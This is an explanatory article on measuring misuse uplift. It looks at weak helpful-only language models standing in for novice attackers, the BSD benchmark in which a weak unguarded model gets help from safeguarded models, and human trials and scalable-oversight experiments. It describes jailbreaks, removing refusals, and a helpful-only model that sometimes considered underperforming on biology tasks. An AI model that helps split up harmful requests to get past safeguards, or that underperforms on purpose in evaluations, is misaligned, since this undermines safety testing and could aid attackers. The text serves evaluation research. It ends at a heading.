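# Helpful-only language models as stand-ins for novice attackers in misuse evaluations

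## What misuse evaluations measure and where helpful-only models come in

A misuse evaluation estimates how much an AI model would help someone deliberately cause serious harm. Most of these evaluations cover cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Many test whether the model would let an untrained person do harm that they could not do before.

Developers write versions of that question into their safety policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes one version, a threshold called CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.

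Exam scores don't show how much a model would help a beginner, because a model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still leave a beginner unable to complete the lab work. Giving the model to beginners and observing them is a direct test, but it takes a lot of time and money. Some researchers therefore replace the beginner with a weaker language model that does not refuse harmful requests, and measure how much the stronger model helps it.

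### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Human uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Their success rate without the model is the baseline. In an invented example, 5 in every 100 beginners complete a task with only a search engine, and 10 in every 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is five percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio. Both figures are correct, but either can mislead if reported alone. If the model had raised success from 50% to 55%, the difference would still be five points, but the ratio would be only 1.1.

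Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio U = HAI / H, where H is the performance of people alone and HAI is the performance of people with the model. The ratio has no units, so researchers can compare a gain in accuracy with a gain in speed. If nobody succeeds without the model, H is zero and U is infinite, and they propose treating that case as a warning flag for a new capability. But a model that raises beginners' success rate from 0% to 1% triggers the same flag as one that raises it from 0% to 60%, so researchers need the difference to distinguish them. Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is low. If two people in a control group of forty succeed, one more success by chance in that group cuts the ratio by a third.

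The choice between relative and absolute uplift also affects comparisons between attackers. State programmes and similarly equipped groups start from a high baseline, so a model may add little in relative terms. Yet, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, even a modest gain could matter more in the hands of people who already have specialist staff and automated laboratories. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. Beginners start from a low baseline, so a large relative gain may amount to only a handful of extra successes.

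Organisations don't all use the word "uplift" in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usage and shows that OpenAI has applied the word to the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that doesn't involve human performance.

### How a trial with people works

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to do the same task with or without the model, then compare the results. If participants chose for themselves, the more technically able might pick the model, and their ability would be mistaken for the model's effect.

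The control group works without the model but usually keeps ordinary internet access, since a real attacker would have it too. The baseline is therefore what people can do with existing tools. Researchers find it increasingly hard to keep AI away from this group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, that control participants can open a commercial chatbot after hours, and that participants who know each other may talk. Any useful AI help that reaches the control group raises the baseline and shrinks the measured uplift.

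Researchers must also decide who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amazon, set education limits for each field. Chemistry participants needed at least one completed college-level course in the subject and could be partway through a degree in it, but could not have finished one. The nuclear group had no minimum and a maximum of two courses. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, by contrast, includes people who have finished a science degree, so a baseline from one of these populations does not carry over to another.

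Participants in the Amazon trial wrote attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model. One group had the model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote plans without it on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. The second measurement is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant effect of meaningful size, only for radiological plans.

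A careful team names a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which it will judge the trial, before the data come in. A team that measures twenty outcomes and picks its favourite afterwards will probably find one that improved by chance. The choice of endpoint can also determine what the trial seems to show, because completing a long procedure from start to finish is much harder than completing any single step.

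A trial also needs enough statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. In the invented example above, success rose from 5% to 10%. By the usual approximation, a trial needs about 700 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting that rise at the conventional 5% significance level. A rise from 5% to 25% takes fewer than 80 per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. They reason that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which reduces false alarms. At that level, detecting the rise from 5% to 10% with the same power would take nearly 1,100 people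 per group.

Trials of this kind have been far smaller than that. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Among those for which they could give a sample size, the largest was OpenAI's biology trial of January 2024, which had 100 participants, 25 per condition. It found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant. Such a result cannot by itself show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to claim safety test directly whether the effect lies within a bound set in advance.

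*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the pursuit of statistical power altogether. It came out of an attempt to run volunteers through a laboratory protocol, and it concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that researchers instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators are not waiting for a single go or no-go answer. This advice seems sound, since a percentage alone doesn't show how people failed. The premise about decisions looks weaker, because Anthropic has to decide whether to treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities, and particular safeguards follow if it does.

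### Helpful-only models and their two roles

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. A helpful-only model follows instructions without refusing harmful ones, either because its developer left out the refusal training or because someone later removed the refusals. If a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who has them can train the refusals away. A safeguarded model is one that a developer deploys with refusal training, filters or monitoring in place.

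Developers keep helpful-only versions because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. Testers need to know because safeguards can fail. A user may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the refusals, or a thief may copy the weights. Anthropic's July 2026 card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports tests of both versions on political influence campaigns. The fully trained version refused, which is a result about its safeguards rather than its capability. The helpful-only version fell well short of running such an operation by itself.

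In evaluations like these, the helpful-only model is the tool under test, and evaluators want it to be as capable as possible. According to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 in its uplift trials and in expert red teaming, where specialists probe a model for dangerous help. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three used only the internet. In the biological trial, five teams each combined a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. Outside experts graded the results.

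Anthropic reports significant uplift for the chemists over the internet-only group, though a control group of three people is small for such a claim. It also discloses that the helpful-only version still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but it does not think this affects its conclusions much. It also says that nobody directly compared this version with the final model, though it expects the two to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities.

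The participants in these two trials were specialists, but CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. For that threshold, Anthropic also ran automated evaluations in which the model worked alone on tasks such as planning how to acquire a pathogen. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it concedes that certainty is difficult. Neither the trials nor the automated evaluations included people with only basic technical backgrounds.

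In principle, a weak helpful-only model can fill that gap by standing in for the person, with a separate, stronger model as the tool. The stand-in must not refuse the task, since a determined attacker would not. It must also be weak, because its failures without help supply the baseline. Model uplift is how much better the stand-in does with the stronger model's help than without it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes its baseline from a weak model in this way, and uses strong helpful-only models to prepare the test questions and check that they have answers.

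Confusing the two roles leads evaluators to test a tool that is too weak or choose a stand-in that is too capable. Either mistake will make them underestimate the danger. A capable stand-in solves the easier tasks unaided, which leaves less room for the tool's help to show.

### The case for a substitute and the case for people

Luca Righetti, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has described a large laboratory study he helped run with 153 novices. It cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. During the eight weeks that participants worked, developers launched four new frontier models. Evaluators can rerun an automated test on each new release.

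Righetti argues that a shortage of people who can organise in-depth trials is a bigger obstacle than money. By his figures, LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions, cost $2.9 million. He proposes running the trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers rely on in between.

Ethical concerns are another reason to look for a substitute for human participants. A trial on a dangerous task may teach participants something dangerous, and researchers cannot let them carry out a real attack. Researchers therefore use safer proxy tasks, whose results do not always predict performance on the real task. Using a model instead avoids teaching participants dangerous skills, but researchers still need proxy tasks because they will not let a model carry out a real attack either.

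Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different shortcut, which is to predict human uplift from benchmark scores with a statistical model and use trials with people only for spot checks. Fitting that model requires data from past trials, and there do not yet seem to be enough of them. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine, most with no public data.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, argue for studying people directly instead of relying on such shortcuts. In these studies, which they call human interaction evaluations, participants use a model or respond to it, and researchers examine the process, the outcome or both. Testing a model in isolation can miss abilities that appear only when a person works with it. It can also exaggerate a danger, for instance when a model produces falsehoods that its users would spot and reject. They cite earlier experiments in which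 the model that scored better on non-interactive tests did not always do better when people used it. If two models can swap ranks once people use them, a score from the model alone is a poor guide to uplift.

Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish marginal risk, which a model adds beyond existing tools, from residual risk, which remains after safeguards. A trial that compares people given a helpful-only model with an internet-only group measures marginal risk. Measuring residual risk requires a trial with the safeguarded model.

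They answer four objections to testing with people. Shared protocols and software could reduce the cost, and reporting rules like those for medical trials could make studies easier to repeat. They propose wider recruitment in response to the complaint that online volunteers are unrepresentative. For the ethical risks, they suggest training and debriefing participants, or using records of past conversations where a live study would be too harmful. These answers are reasonable but do little about delay. A shared protocol may shorten the preparation, but participants still need their eight weeks in the laboratory.

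They think using simulated people deserves research but warn that it brings its own ethical and practical problems. They also want studies with people to check the validity of tests without them, such as those that use a stand-in model.

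## The benchmark that puts a weak unsafe model in the novice's place

Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) to test defences against an attacker with two models, not to study novices. One is a weak open-weight model that does not refuse requests, and the other is a stronger commercial model with safeguards. The weak model attempts a harmful task and gets help from the stronger one. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much that help adds and whether a provider could detect it from a user's requests over time. A stateful defence is one that keeps a record of earlier requests.

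The paper, posted in June 2025 and revised in April 2026, suggests in a single paragraph of an appendix that the weak model could also take a person's place.

### An argument for the day open-weight models catch up

The benchmark's design assumes that open-weight models are weaker than commercial ones. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models have trailed by at least six months, but they acknowledge that the gap is closing. If it closed completely, an attacker would have much less reason to seek help from a commercial model, but the appendix gives three reasons why measuring that help would still be useful.

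One rationale for the benchmark is that helpful-only models may serve as "cheap (but imperfect) substitutes for non-expert humans". If so, how much a weak model gains from a strong one is evidence about human uplift, regardless of which models attackers have. In the paper's cybersecurity example, a weaker model stands in for a person with beginning-to-intermediate software engineering ability. It works through the stages of an attack as that person would and passes whatever it cannot do alone to the commercial model. A footnote compares this assumption to the one behind scalable oversight research, where weak models take the place of human judges.

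The other two reasons are about models rather than people. First, a provider may run a model much faster than an attacker could run the same weights at home, and may have connected it to useful tools or private data. In the paper's illustration, the provider gets a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and the attacker gets one. Second, a commercial model that is weaker overall may still have a specific strength, such as long and consistent reasoning, that an unguarded model with wider knowledge lacks. Brown and colleagues did not test the claim about people, and they did not need to, because either of these reasons would justify the benchmark by itself.

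The choice of weak model depends on which of the two uses it serves. If it is part of the attacker's equipment, evaluators should use the best open-weight model available, since a sensible attacker would. If it is a stand-in for a novice, they should use one that struggles about as much as a novice does. Because open-weight models improve every year while novices' skill does not, an evaluator who keeps upgrading the weak model to match attackers will eventually have a stand-in that no longer resembles a novice.

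The claim also has a problem in the situation for which Brown and colleagues offer it, when open-weight models equal commercial ones. A novice can then download an open-weight model for free, so their baseline is what they can do with that model, and a commercial model may add very little. A weak stand-in working alone has no such tool, so its measured uplift would stay large. That uplift would show roughly how much AI helps a beginner who otherwise has no AI help. Regulators may well want to know that, but it differs from the commercial model's marginal risk.

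### The formula and the fifty questions

Brown and colleagues define the misuse rate as the share of harmful tasks in a set T that a model completes correctly. Misuse uplift is the difference between two such rates:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the rate with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the rate when the weak model faces the tasks directly. The difference is model uplift in percentage points. This measure improves on older safety benchmarks, which mostly count how often a model produces forbidden text, because it subtracts what the attacker could do without the strong model. Vaccaro and colleagues also want evaluators to ask whether a model increases the harm users can do, rather than whether it ever emits dangerous content, but they want the users to be real people.

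The questions have to meet three criteria. Weak models must do no better on them than random guessing, so that any improvement from help can be seen. Strong safeguarded models must refuse them, because a question that all models answer cannot test a safeguard. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading earlier misuse dataset, without refusing. Finally, a strong helpful-only model must be able to answer the questions correctly, so that success is possible.

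To get such questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's multiple-choice questions into more harmful ones, and collected 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 to which three strong models, all willing to answer, gave the same answer. From those, they kept the 1,227 that the Claude models refused, and then only the ones that two weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates, and some on cybersecurity.

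Qwen2.5-7B alone scored close to chance (25% with four options) on the biology questions. With GPT-5 as its helper it reached 45.3%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.3%. Brown and colleagues ran a control in which Qwen2.5-7B went through the same steps with itself as the helper. Its score stayed between about 28% and 33%, so most of the gain must come from the stronger models.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the weak model's requests, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it knows less biology than Gemini. A BSD score depends on both what the helper knows and how often its safeguards let requests through. Anyone comparing a BSD score with the result of a human trial would first have to make sure that both used the same kind of helper.

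### What has to hold for the proxy to work

Let m0 be the stand-in's success rate without help and m1 its rate with help, and let h0 and h1 be the same two rates for novices. Model uplift is m1 − m0 and human uplift is h1 − h0. If an evaluator reports the first as an estimate of the second, the error is

(m1 − m0) − (h1 − h0) = (m1 − h1) − (m0 − h0)

The right-hand side is the difference between the stand-in's gap from novices with help and its gap without help. The error is zero unless help changes the gap, so the stand-in doesn't need to perform at a novice's level. If it scores ten points below novices in both conditions, the ten points cancel.

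An invented example shows how an evaluator might miss this. Without help, the stand-in solves 5% of the tasks, while novices solve 15% because they can search the web. With help, the stand-in solves 45% and novices only 30%, because some of them misunderstand the advice or give up. Model uplift is 40 points and human uplift is 15, so the error is (45 − 30) − (5 − 15), or 25 points. The stand-in is too weak without help and too strong with it, and both faults inflate the estimate. An evaluator who pooled the two conditions would find an average of 25% for the stand-in and 22.5% for novices, and would probably conclude that the stand-in was a good match.

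Matching the baseline alone isn't enough either. If m0 equals h0, the error is m1 − h1, and nobody can know its size without observing novices use the help.

If the evaluator reports uplift as a ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues prefer, the ratio of stand-in to novice performance must instead be the same with and without help. Suppose help takes a stand-in from 10% to 30% and novices from 20% to 40%. Both gain 20 points, so the stand-in gives the right difference, but its success rate triples while the novices' only doubles. A stand-in can get both measures right only if it matches novices both with and without help, or if the help changes nothing. An evaluator who validates a stand-in on differences therefore can't quote its ratios.

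Comparing two helpers is easier. If the same stand-in works with strong model A and then with strong model B, its baseline cancels when one uplift is subtracted from the other. The stand-in then only needs to score above or below novices by the same amount with both helpers. So a poor stand-in could still correctly show which model helps beginners more, even if it badly misestimates how much each one helps.

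### One helper, four stand-ins

Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. The scores below are shares of the fifty questions. Kimi K2's score alone and its gain from GPT-5 were calculated by subtraction from its other figures.

| Stand-in | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.34 | 0.71 | +0.37 | 0.81 | +0.47 |
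| Kimi K2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | +0.26 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.68 | 0.78 | +0.10 | 0.88 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.85 | +0.12 |

On the same questions, GPT-5 adds 37 points to one stand-in's score and nothing to another's. The scores with GPT-5's help are within seven points of each other, while the scores without it span 39 points. The differences in uplift therefore come almost entirely from how well the stand-ins score without help.

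Llama's baseline is low partly because of refusals rather than ignorance. Brown and colleagues point out that it refused some of the questions, as did Kimi K2. A refusal counts as a failure, so it scores worse than a guess. If Llama had done as well as Qwen2.5-72B on the questions it answered, refusing half of all the questions would have been enough to lower its score to 0.34. Under that assumption, training the refusals away would cut its uplift from GPT-5 to three points. Brown and colleagues say this training takes only modest effort, so a determined attacker would not be limited to Llama's baseline.

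The comparison between helpers is much more consistent across stand-ins. All four score 7 to 12 points higher with Gemini than with GPT-5. We would expect this from the algebra, but novices might not rank the two helpers the same way.

Uplift varies partly because some models have less room to improve. A model that already gets 73% right can gain at most 27 points. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a similar pattern as a "headroom law". In that study, strong models wrote software to help weaker ones on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. GPT-5.4-mini, which started at 0.488, improved on every test. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 0.761, improved on essentially only one and got worse on some tasks it already handled well.

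Headroom doesn't fully explain the BSD results, however. With GPT-5's help, Llama closed 56% of the distance between its baseline and a perfect score, Qwen2.5-72B closed 31%, and Qwen3-235B closed none. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a badly chosen stand-in by dividing its gain by its headroom.

Skill at using help also varies independently of knowledge. Brown and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to make better use of a helper. The training didn't improve its performance without a strong model, but with OpenAI's o3 as the helper, the success rate rose from 52.0% to 68.8%. Two people who know equally little biology could differ in the same way if one has spent a year working with chatbots. A stand-in that matches novices on knowledge may therefore be much better or worse than they are at getting answers out of a model.

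### What fifty filtered questions can support

Qwen2.5-7B was one of the two models whose failures determined which questions were kept. It also supplied the baseline, so its near-chance score results from how Brown and colleagues selected the questions and doesn't show what weak models can do in biology. The last filter removed 1,177 of the 1,227 questions that reached it, which by the filter's rule means that the weak models got them right at least twice in five runs. Uplift measured on all 1,227 would be far smaller.

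Filtering out easy questions is reasonable for testing defences, since an attacker needs no help with them, but it biases estimates of human uplift. The filter removes only questions that are easy for a small language model, so some that are easy for a beginner remain. A biology student with a textbook might answer in a minute a question that Qwen2.5-7B gets wrong every time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that benchmark designers often select tasks that current models struggle with, which skews comparisons with people. Here, that selection lowers m0 relative to h0, which inflates the uplift estimate unless the gap with help shifts by as much.

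The difficulty of the questions also depends on which model does the filtering. When Brown and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B as the weak model, the same procedure yielded 126 easier biology questions. One could filter on the failures of actual novices instead, but that would require recruiting novices to attempt many questions, and the researchers used a stand-in to avoid that expense.

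Brown and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks because an attacker could solve most of their tasks with internet searches or an unguarded open-weight model, but their own baseline, r_weak, includes the model and not the searches. In human trials, h0 includes whatever the control group can find online, while m0 includes only what a small model learned in training. Giving the stand-in a search tool in both conditions would bring the two baselines closer and should be one of the easier fixes.

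Brown and colleagues count an answer as correct if DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it, rather than having an expert supply the answers. They cite earlier work that also uses agreement between models. The method is sound to the extent that the three models make mistakes independently, but models trained on much the same text may well share mistakes. A helper with the same misconception would then get credit for it, and a novice who looked up the right answer would lose a mark.

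GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions it voted on. A Qwen3 model, from the same family as one of the voters, has the highest unaided score of the four large stand-ins. A model whose choices helped define the right answers starts with an advantage, which may partly explain why the Qwen3 model gained nothing from GPT-5.

A comparison by Brown and colleagues suggests that the answer key isn't arbitrary. They ranked ten models by their BSD scores and by a combined measure of biology ability taken from other tests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. A badly corrupted key would be unlikely to produce such a high correlation. The result shows that stronger models do better on BSD, but the test involved no people, so it can't show that the questions would separate beginners from experts.

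The benchmark has fifty questions, so the gain of 0.10 for Qwen2.5-72B amounts to five questions. Brown and colleagues give margins of 0.02 or 0.03 on the scores with help, which look too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the fifty are a sample from all the questions one might have asked, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06. Their margins seem to describe how much the score varies when the same models attempt the same questions again.

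Nobody has supplied BSD's values for h0 and h1, so nobody can calculate the error. Obtaining them would also be awkward, because Brown and colleagues release the questions only to researchers who apply for access, and the refusal criterion requires every question to ask for something a model provider considers too harmful to answer. They tried difficult maths questions and standard jailbreaking tasks, but none met both the difficulty and refusal criteria. A trial with volunteers would therefore need different questions, which would make it hard to tell whether a difference in results came from the questions or the people.

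### Matching a model to a beginner

The reference that Brown and colleagues give for their software engineering example is Kwa and colleagues, whose work at METR measures models by the length of task they can complete. They assembled 170 tasks in software and research, timed skilled people on most of them, and ran the models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. To find it they fit the curve

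p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes people who succeed at it, and h is the horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives one half when t equals h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

An evaluator could estimate such a curve for novices working alone and then look for a model with the same horizon. The published timings don't provide the novice's curve, because the people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top hundred universities. Even they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks. A task that takes them an hour may take a beginner a week, or the beginner may never finish it.

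METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the working time in a horizon is best read as that of someone "low-context", who has only just joined a company or does contract work for it from outside. Such a person may still be highly skilled, since a new hire can have twenty years of experience and not yet know the company's code. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, contractors who lacked that context took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times. If two groups of skilled programmers can differ that much, a horizon measured against one of them is weak evidence of what people with no training could do.

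Even if someone measured novices properly and found a model with the same 50% horizon of one hour, the two success curves would match only at that point. Kwa and colleagues find that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. Suppose the 80% horizon is 12 minutes for this model and 30 minutes for the novices, whose success drops more steeply as tasks get longer. The formula then gives the model a 20% chance of success on five-hour tasks and the novices about 4%. The stand-in's baseline would be about five times too high on those tasks, and a serious attack is likely to be a long task.

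These comparisons concern only unaided work, so even a perfect match on horizon would bring m0 into line with h0 without changing m1 − h1. In METR (2026), one of the horizon paper's main authors warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. According to the same note, horizons have grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, so an evaluator would have to match a specific version of a model and keep using it.

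People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can debug a program in an hour can usually also install software and follow a written procedure. Such inferences are risky with models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says that an important limitation of the original measurements was that they covered only software and research tasks, and METR now expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark of simple desktop tasks, on which people scored about 73% and typically needed under two minutes, while the best systems of the time scored little over 40%. Yet the same generation of systems could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

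Evaluators have to match a model to beginners separately for each kind of task. A model matched on programming may know far more virology than any beginner, and one matched on virology questions may be unable to carry out the steps it describes. For most chemical and biological tasks, nobody has published human timings like METR's, so evaluators would have to collect them first.

Researchers also haven't settled which people the model should match. Gupta and colleagues note that uplift studies define non-experts differently. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, uplift may depend on many characteristics of the user in ways that researchers do not yet understand, and several of the experts interviewed for it suggested recording participants' education, scientific background, experience with AI and habits of thought. A single stand-in fixes all of these at values nobody chose. *Towards interactive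 evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), by Ibrahim and colleagues, criticises standard evaluations for assuming that every user has the same experience, and a test with one stand-in makes the same assumption. Running several stand-ins of different ability would at least give a range of results, if evaluators chose each one to resemble some group of people.

An alternative to choosing a weak model is to remove some of a more capable model's knowledge, as *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The purpose is educational, since students can learn by teaching a model that really doesn't know the material, and the method can produce different levels of ignorance. It could also be useful in misuse evaluations. A small model such as Qwen2.5-7B is poor at biology but also worse at reading and reasoning than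 many adults, whereas a larger model with its biology knowledge removed might be ignorant in roughly the way an intelligent beginner is. Testing whether it would also gain from help as a beginner does would still require human participants.

### How people differ from the stand-in when they get help

Some differences between people and stand-ins make model uplift too high. BSD questions are fully stated and list the right answer among four options. A person attempting something harmful has to work out what the problem is, what to ask, and which details the helper needs. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) finds that AI agents succeed less often when the simulated users they serve leave things out. Real beginners leave things out all the time, often because they don't know a detail matters.

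The weak model also reads all the help it receives, uses it as instructed and does not give up. Novices are less reliable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, adds that they may fail to recognise a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. A weak model shares these last two weaknesses, so only part of the novices' unreliability counts against the proxy. But Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that people leave much of the available help unused.

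Other differences make model uplift too low. A person learns from each explanation and is better prepared for the next question, while the stand-in answers every question with the same weights and no memory of earlier ones. In BSD, the weak model could consult the strong one at most twelve times per question, whereas Zhang's participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, so they could try something, see it fail and come back with a better question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes automated assessments in general as reproducible and broad but limited in modelling this kind of back and forth.

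A small model may also be unable to use good help. With GPT-5 as the helper, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3%, while the four larger stand-ins reached between 71% and 78%. The comparison is rough because Brown and colleagues ran the larger models with somewhat different settings, but it suggests that the smallest stand-in failed to use help that a better reader would have used. An adult who knows no biology but can follow a careful explanation might do better than Qwen2.5-7B.

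Web search can either lower or raise the uplift human novices get from the helper. Novices with search can do more alone, which lowers uplift and makes tests of a stand-in without search overstate the helper's benefit. But they can also use search to check the helper's answers and discard bad ones, which raises uplift. Which effect is larger will depend on the task. If the answer is in a textbook, search may leave the helper with little to add. If it is hard to find but easy to confirm once proposed, a novice with both tools could gain far more than the stand-in did.

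## Human and model judges in the same debates, and the comparison with scalable oversight

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers. This becomes harder when a system knows more than its judges, because someone who can't solve a problem may not notice that a proposed solution is wrong. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that would let people keep supervising such systems reliably. Brown and colleagues compare their use of a weak model to this field's assumptions, citing *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022).

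That paper develops an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then use the method under test to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts check the answers, and if too many are wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. In Cotra's example, the task is giving medical advice, and the language model has absorbed much medical research along with outdated findings and social media posts. People with no medical training would try to get only sound advice from it, and clinicians would then grade the result. The aim is a method that works the first time, so that people could rely on it where no expert can check the answers.

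### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with answer keys. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU draws on practice exams from high-school to professional level, so participants often lacked the knowledge to answer. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

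Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant was a helpful-only model from Anthropic, used as the tool rather than as the novice.

The assistant raised people's scores from 57.2% to 75.4% on MMLU, an uplift of about 18 points, and from 48.6% to 76.8% on QuALITY, an uplift of about 28 points. People with the assistant also beat the model alone by about ten points on both sets, even when the researchers used their best method of prompting it. Participants had found ways to catch the model's mistakes. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations that they could look up in the story.

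These checks did not always work. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject to challenge them.

Adding a person may also have helped because the assistant was weak. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two later studies in which people consulted a more accurate model, and the methods meant to help them gave no overall advantage. A person can improve on a mediocre model by correcting its obvious errors, but a strong model makes fewer of them. Zhang's finding that models alone often beat the novices using them fits this explanation.

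In each group of five, one participant did far better without help than the other four. The one in the MMLU group scored 84%, and the one in the QuALITY group scored 89%. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can supply. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Their choice makes sense for a test of oversight, but it would be hard to defend in a misuse trial, because a beginner with unusual talent is among the people an evaluator should worry about most.

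All the non-experts in this experiment were people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studies weak models supervising stronger ones, likewise describes sandwiching as using weak and strong humans. The experiment supports the idea that non-experts can gain from a stronger assistant, but it provides no evidence that a weak language model would gain by the same amount.

### Weak models in the judge's seat

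*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), is a closer parallel to the misuse proposal. They used language models "as stand-ins for human judges" to reduce cost and run experiments faster. They made about five million model calls across nine tasks with 128 questions each, a scale that would be impractical with people.

The researchers mainly tested two methods. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so the judge cannot simply trust the adviser.

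Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the adviser. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but whether debate was better than no help depended on the judge. On tasks where every participant had the same text, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. The difference was not statistically significant for Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse after a debate between copies of itself than alone.

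Changing the stand-in could therefore turn a gain into a loss. An evaluator with only these results would not know whether debate helps people on such tasks.

Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation and suggest a study that includes them. They also examined twelve logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong. Eleven of the errors came from the judge's faulty reasoning, although the debater arguing for the right answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Only a test with people could show whether human judges would have acted on those objections.

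### People and models on the same questions

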